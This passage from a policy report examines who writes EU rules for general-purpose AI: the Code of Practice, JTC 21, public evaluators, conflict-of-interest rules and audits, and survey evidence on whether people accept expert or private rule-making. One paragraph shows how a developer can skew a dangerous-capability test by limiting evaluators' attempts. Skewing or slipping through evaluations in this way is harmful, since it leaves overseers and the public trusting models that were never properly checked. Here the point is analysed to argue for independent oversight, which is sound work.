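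Meta's row shows that membership of the Forum commits a company to little, since a developer can help write the industry's safety advice and still refuse the public version of it.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

Most people who have worked closely with the newest models are employees of the companies that built them. They see a model months before release, with its safeguards off, and they know which tests it failed. Small committees therefore face a worse version of the problem JTC 21 has with hiring systems, because a buyer of hiring software can at least watch it work.

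Academics and independent laboratories know how to test for dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, and most of them work at universities. But outside experts lack knowledge of a particular unreleased model, and only its developer can give them that.

Evaluators' findings depend on the terms of access. Suppose a model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent in one of every 200 attempts. An evaluator who can make 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing this happen (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). With 600 attempts, the chance is about 95%. If the developer allows a week of access and 100 attempts, a skilled and honest evaluator will probably report that the model is safe, and the developer will have shaped the result without anyone lying.

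### What standards bodies can do

The Act lets developers rely on the Code only until harmonised standards cover the same duties, so a committee like JTC 21 may one day replace the thirteen drafters. Roberts and Ziosi studied whether standards bodies can do this kind of work. They interviewed 50 people who write standards, use them or work in rival organisations, using fairness in large language models as a case study.

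The interviewees thought well of the established bodies' reputation and procedures but doubted that those bodies could keep up. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, while the Code took a little over nine. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these bring less scrutiny and more risk of capture. Wider participation also slowed the work, because newcomers reopened points on which members had nearly agreed.

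They also found that standards bodies handle questions of value poorly, because members have to put every disagreement in technical terms. One interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to use in Britain. The rule treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below 80% of the most successful group's.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is already established, and leave detailed tests to more agile partners such as consortia and government AI institutes. Under this approach, a committee like JTC 21 could standardise how to run an incident-reporting system or protect a data centre for the most capable models, while others would design tests for biological risk.

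That is sensible as a division of skills, but less so as a division of authority. As Roberts and Ziosi say, the agile bodies are agile partly because they work closely with developers. They also report that companies such as OpenAI are largely absent from standards bodies and prefer these newer forums. Moving the hardest questions there would give the companies more influence over them. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the Code, which gives her rare knowledge of the alternative and some interest in defending it. Fairness is also an imperfect stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Countries disagree about what fair hiring means, but none of them wants its citizens to be able to make nerve agents at home, so they should find it easier to agree on the aim and about as hard to agree on the threshold.

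### Public testers, conflict rules, audits and paid experts

With public evaluators, developers would no longer choose who tests their models. Before August 2026, EU bodies relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model but could have declined. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules in force since 10 August, which set out how the Commission obtains access to a model and appoints independent experts to test it. The Commission has few staff to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety. If eight developers each release four major models a year, that is little more than one safety employee for each of the 32 models, without counting other work such as answering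 complaints. No evaluation under the new powers has been published yet, so the evidence is only about the Commission's capacity to evaluate models.

Conflict-of-interest rules have a better record, within limits. The Commission said it could not impose them on JTC 21 without losing every AI provider's engineers. But it found thirteen drafters without financial interests, and later 60 panel members who publish declarations of interest. Critics of the Code mostly attacked the companies' access to the drafters and seldom the drafters' motives, which suggests that the rule worked. The rule can't remove subtler ties. Miles Brundage, a panel member, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and that experience is probably part of why he is useful. The pool of experts is also small. Bengio and three other drafters of the Code, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, now sit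 on the panel, which advises on enforcing the rules they wrote.

The panel can act on its own initiative. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority can send the AI Office an alert about a model, which may lead the Commission to evaluate it. A third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information. These powers give the panel a real way to challenge a model, and no developer has a vote on the panel.

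An audit's independence depends on who pays for it. The AI Office is working on a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, reports that the feedback was positive but included concerns, and that participants suggested criteria for financial independence. An evaluator that earns €1.2 million of its €2 million yearly income from one developer would find it hard to fail that developer's next model, however strict its methods. The Code currently has each company appoint its own evaluators, which does not weaken this pressure. A fund that all developers pay into, and from which the AI Office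 assigns evaluators, would weaken it.

Paying public-interest experts addresses a shortage of time more than a shortage of talent. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in standards work, about twice as long as drafting the Code took. Short project grants are therefore a poor fit. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants, but they found few examples. Inviting experts to comment on early drafts costs less, but some of the civil society experts they interviewed doubted that anything short of full participation would give them influence.

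The four remedies depend on one another. A paid consumer expert on a committee can demand a stricter test, but needs a public evaluator's results to show that the present one misses something. The evaluator needs legal access to the model, and someone with a mandate has to decide what result is bad enough to stop a release. The EU has provided for the first three, at least on paper. The Commission has the power to restrict a model, but it has not yet had to say publicly how much risk would lead it to do so.

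## Surveys and experiments on whether people accept expert rule-making

Few of the experts who write rules for AI have to win over the people those rules govern. Public acceptance still matters, because a committee that people distrust may lose its mandate, or firms may ignore its rules. Researchers have measured acceptance of social media companies, international organisations and the body that coordinates internet names. These studies measured whether people see a body as legitimate, not whether it has the right to decide, and none covered committees that write rules for AI.

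### Expert panels, juries and algorithms

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether social media users care who decides which posts to remove. They recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and kept the 93 who passed attention checks.

Each participant saw four real posts that might count as hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation. The researchers had picked most of the posts because an earlier group of users disagreed about them. For each post, participants read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of Facebook users had decided to remove it or leave it up. The researchers assigned both the decision and the decision-maker at random, and told participants so only at the end.

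Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 5, covering their satisfaction with how the decider had handled the post, whether it was trustworthy, whether it could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The total could vary by 20 points.

The researchers expected juries to score highest because of their democratic appeal, but expert panels scored 1.81 points above algorithms and 1.68 above juries. Expert panels also scored 1.02 points above paid contractors, but the standard error was 0.60, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports experts over juries of fellow users, but not clearly over contractors who apply the company's rules.

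A quarter of the participants praised the experts' training, and 42% said in some form that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator. Few gave independence from Facebook as a reason. Perceived impartiality didn't guarantee trust, since 51% called the algorithm the most impartial decider but only 30% called it the most trustworthy.

A standards committee could claim both trained members and group decisions. But the participants learned very little about how the panel would be chosen, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?" They might have given a lower score to a panel whose members mostly worked for companies with a stake in the decision, which critics say is true of JTC 21. Pan and colleagues also note that they studied who enforces rules, and that the results may not apply to who writes them. People who accept experts enforcing rules may still object to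 experts writing them.

### Agreeing with the result

Participants also gave their own opinion of each post, so the researchers could measure how closely the decision matched it. Each step up the five-point scale of agreement added 1.87 points to the decider's score, slightly more than the gap between the algorithm and the expert panel. Deciders scored more than 7 points higher when participants completely agreed with the decision than when they completely disagreed.

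Part of that effect arises because one of the five statements in the score was about satisfaction with the particular decision, and people are more satisfied with decisions they agree with. But a single statement can account for at most 4 of the 7.4 points, which leaves at least 3.4, nearly twice the largest gap between any two deciders.

Disagreeing with a decision lowered people's ratings of the expert panel about as much as it lowered their ratings of the other deciders, so there was no sign that an expert process reconciled people to decisions they disliked. The study was small enough to miss a modest cushioning effect, but its estimates don't even tend in that direction. Experts were rated higher than the other deciders both by people who agreed with them and by people who didn't, but those who disagreed still rated them much lower than those who agreed. By these estimates, a user who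 is neutral about an algorithm's decision would rate the algorithm about two points higher than a user who strongly disagrees with an expert panel would rate the panel.

Research on courts is more encouraging. Pan and colleagues cite the political scientist James Gibson on *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 US presidential election. Compliance was quick, and the Supreme Court's standing did not measurably fall. Gibson emphasises that a reservoir of good will helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. There is also evidence that people feel more fairly treated when authorities explain a decision or let them give their views, even if they lose. Other research finds that outcomes matter more to people with strong moral convictions on the issue.

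Technical committees have little of that good will, because most people have never heard of them. They can offer the equivalent of a hearing, but mainly to those who take part. A consumer group that gets a reasoned reply to its comment may accept a clause it opposed. CEN and CENELEC risk losing that acceptance by postponing such replies until after publication, as the October 2025 package allows. Someone rejected by a hiring system never had a hearing and knows only that they were rejected.

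These ratings also measure only what people say. Debian's vote on AI-written code comes closer to measuring behaviour, because the losing side had to decide whether to stay in the project.

### One sentence about an international organisation

A much larger experiment tested which qualities of an institution raise people's confidence in it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. The polling company YouGov provided the samples and matched them to each country's population by age, education, gender and party.

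The researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups of about 820. Six groups read one sentence that described an organisation favourably, for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public", and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The seventh group gave a rating without reading anything. Everyone did this three times, for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

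| What the sentence described | Type of quality | Rise in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Meetings in public | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so the experiment is good evidence that people care about how an institution works as well as what it achieves. But the effects are small. A rise of 0.425 is equivalent to about two people in five each giving a score one point higher. The researchers argue that repeated exposure in real life would have a larger effect than a single sentence. That is plausible, but real audiences also hear from critics, and no participant read the criticism that the UN's public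 meetings are a show and the real bargaining happens elsewhere.

The experiment provides little evidence about how people view expertise, because its sentence on "technocratic" procedure described efficient decisions, not decisions by people who know the subject. The ranking of the six qualities is also weak evidence, because a different sentence about equal say might have ranked higher.

The results differed by subject. For the IMF, every sentence except the one on equal say significantly raised confidence. For military conflict, only the two sentences on democracy did, one about public meetings and the other about good effects on democracy within countries. For climate change, none did. Smaller samples explain some of this difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a comparison of two groups of 820 would detect a true effect of 0.256 points only about half the time.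 But chance alone is unlikely to have hidden all six effects for climate change.

Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* suggests that people may trust the UN's climate body because it works on climate change, so its procedures have less effect on their trust. The IMF's goals are more contested. If the same holds for AI, people might trust a body that tries to stop models from helping to make nerve agents because of its purpose, while a body that decides how much unequal treatment a hiring system may show would need a convincing procedure. This is a guess based on three organisations, none of which deals with AI.

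### ICANN from inside and outside

The closest measured case of a technical body that makes rules for a large community is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), founded in 1998. It oversees the system that makes a web address lead to the same site everywhere. Companies, engineers, academics, civil society groups and individual users help make its policy, and governments advise it through a committee. By 2020 its rules affected 4.7 billion regular internet users, very few of whom had any contact with it.

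Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, asked people more and less closely involved with ICANN how much confidence they had in it. They interviewed participants in internet governance in 2018 and 2019. With colleagues, they ran a separate survey of leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society, mostly in six countries.

| Group | People surveyed | Average confidence |
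|---|---|---|
| ICANN's staff | 132 | 3.11 out of 4 |
| Its board | 30 | 3.00 out of 4 |
| Participants in its policy work | 305 | 2.45 out of 4 |
| People active in internet governance but not in ICANN | 62 | 2.18 out of 4 |
| Leaders outside internet policy | 860, of whom half gave no opinion | 1.70 out of 3 |

Confidence falls from "high" among staff and board members to just above "moderate" among informed outsiders. The average in the last row isn't directly comparable because it uses a different scale. The most important figure in that row may be the 49.7% who didn't know or didn't answer, even though their work involves public affairs. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN.

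Insiders may be more confident because they know more, for example about safeguards that outsiders never see. They may also be defending their own work and salaries. The gap can widen too when dissatisfied participants leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 participants rate a body at 3 and 40 rate it at 1, the average is 2.2. If half of the 40 leave, the average rises to 2.5.

In the survey, informed outsiders and ICANN insiders each scored the body they attended higher, which hints at loyalty. The outsiders, whom the researchers found among regular participants in the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion body, gave that forum 2.52 and ICANN 2.18. The insiders gave the forum 2.02 and ICANN 2.54.

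Both groups, however, gave the IETF their highest rating: 3.14 from ICANN's insiders and 2.80 from the informed outsiders. This is the best evidence that a technical body with open procedures can win the confidence of people who don't run it. But about one in six respondents felt unable to rate it, and respondents generally preferred bodies in which governments have little say. The interviews also predate the IETF's dispute over AI preferences by years, and publishers who want payment for their articles might rate it differently.

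Public opinion of JTC 21 is harder to measure than opinion of ICANN because JTC 21 is newer and less well known. If a pollster described it in a sentence and asked the public to rate it, most people would be reacting to that sentence. JTC 21 would probably get higher ratings if it were described as "independent experts" than as "people who mostly work for companies", and each description fits some of its members. Polls that ask whether people trust "experts" or "companies" to govern AI have the same problem, since many of the experts work for the companies.

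### What insiders notice and forgive

*Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), by the same researchers, uses the interviews with 467 staff, board members and participants to examine whether unequal influence lowers confidence in ICANN. Large majorities saw inequalities of influence, especially between strong and weak English speakers and between richer and poorer regions. Those on the weaker side usually found the inequalities more troubling. Women, for example, rated inequality between the sexes as a bigger problem than men did.

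But these concerns were almost never associated with lower confidence in ICANN, except for concern about inequality between the global North and South. When interviewers asked people to explain their confidence, only 20 of the 467 mentioned any of the five inequalities in the study.

Satisfaction with ICANN's accountability predicted confidence far more strongly. Each step up in satisfaction was associated with 3.56 times the odds of being in a higher category of confidence. If an insider had an even chance of reporting at least "high" confidence, an insider one step more satisfied would have about a 78% chance. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because people who already trust ICANN judge its accountability generously.

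Participants also rated the importance of various features from 0 to 4. They gave 3.86 to transparency, 3.81 to decisions based on the best knowledge, and 3.67 to letting all interested groups take part. All three scores are close to the maximum, perhaps because respondents did not have to choose between them. In a related conference paper, *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte report that participants were less satisfied with the fairness of ICANN's procedures than with its purpose and technical results.

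Inequality may have a weak effect because participants blame the wider world for it and credit ICANN for its translation services and its support for poorer regions. ICANN may also have co-opted those who stay, so that they adopt its priorities. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way, members' confidence in a committee is poor evidence that its membership is fair. A high score from JTC 21's experts, for example, would not show that consumers have enough influence there. The survey also suggests that pressure to rebalance a committee will have to come mostly from outside, since Jongen and Scholte expect insiders to put other goals first when money and time are short.

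The survey question may also not measure legitimacy as the researchers define it, which is a deep approval that survives bad decisions. Their interviewers asked about confidence in ICANN's "current workings". Someone may think ICANN works well now and still deny that a private body should run the internet's address system, or accept its authority but think it is performing badly this year.

### When private rules weaken support for a law

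Acceptance of private rules may weaken support for public ones. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

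Writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained why this might appeal to companies. A firm that does slightly more than the law requires can signal that the industry is dealing with the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. The firm doesn't have to lobby anyone, and the people it influences may never notice that their demands have softened.

Even a small effect can decide whether a law passes. If 55% of voters support a new safety law, and a voluntary code persuades one in ten of those supporters that the law is no longer needed, support falls to 49.5%. Those voters may be right to change their minds if the code achieves most of what the law would have at a lower cost, but they are mistaken if they assume the code is stricter than it is, and few of them will have read it.

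The experiments concerned pollution, where voters have decades of experience with both public and private rules. Public opinion on AI is less settled, so a voluntary code could influence it more, or people might distrust AI companies too much for a code to have any effect. If the pattern carries over to AI, a forum that every leading developer has joined would reduce demand for a law more than a declaration that several of them have not signed, even if the forum's rules were no stricter.
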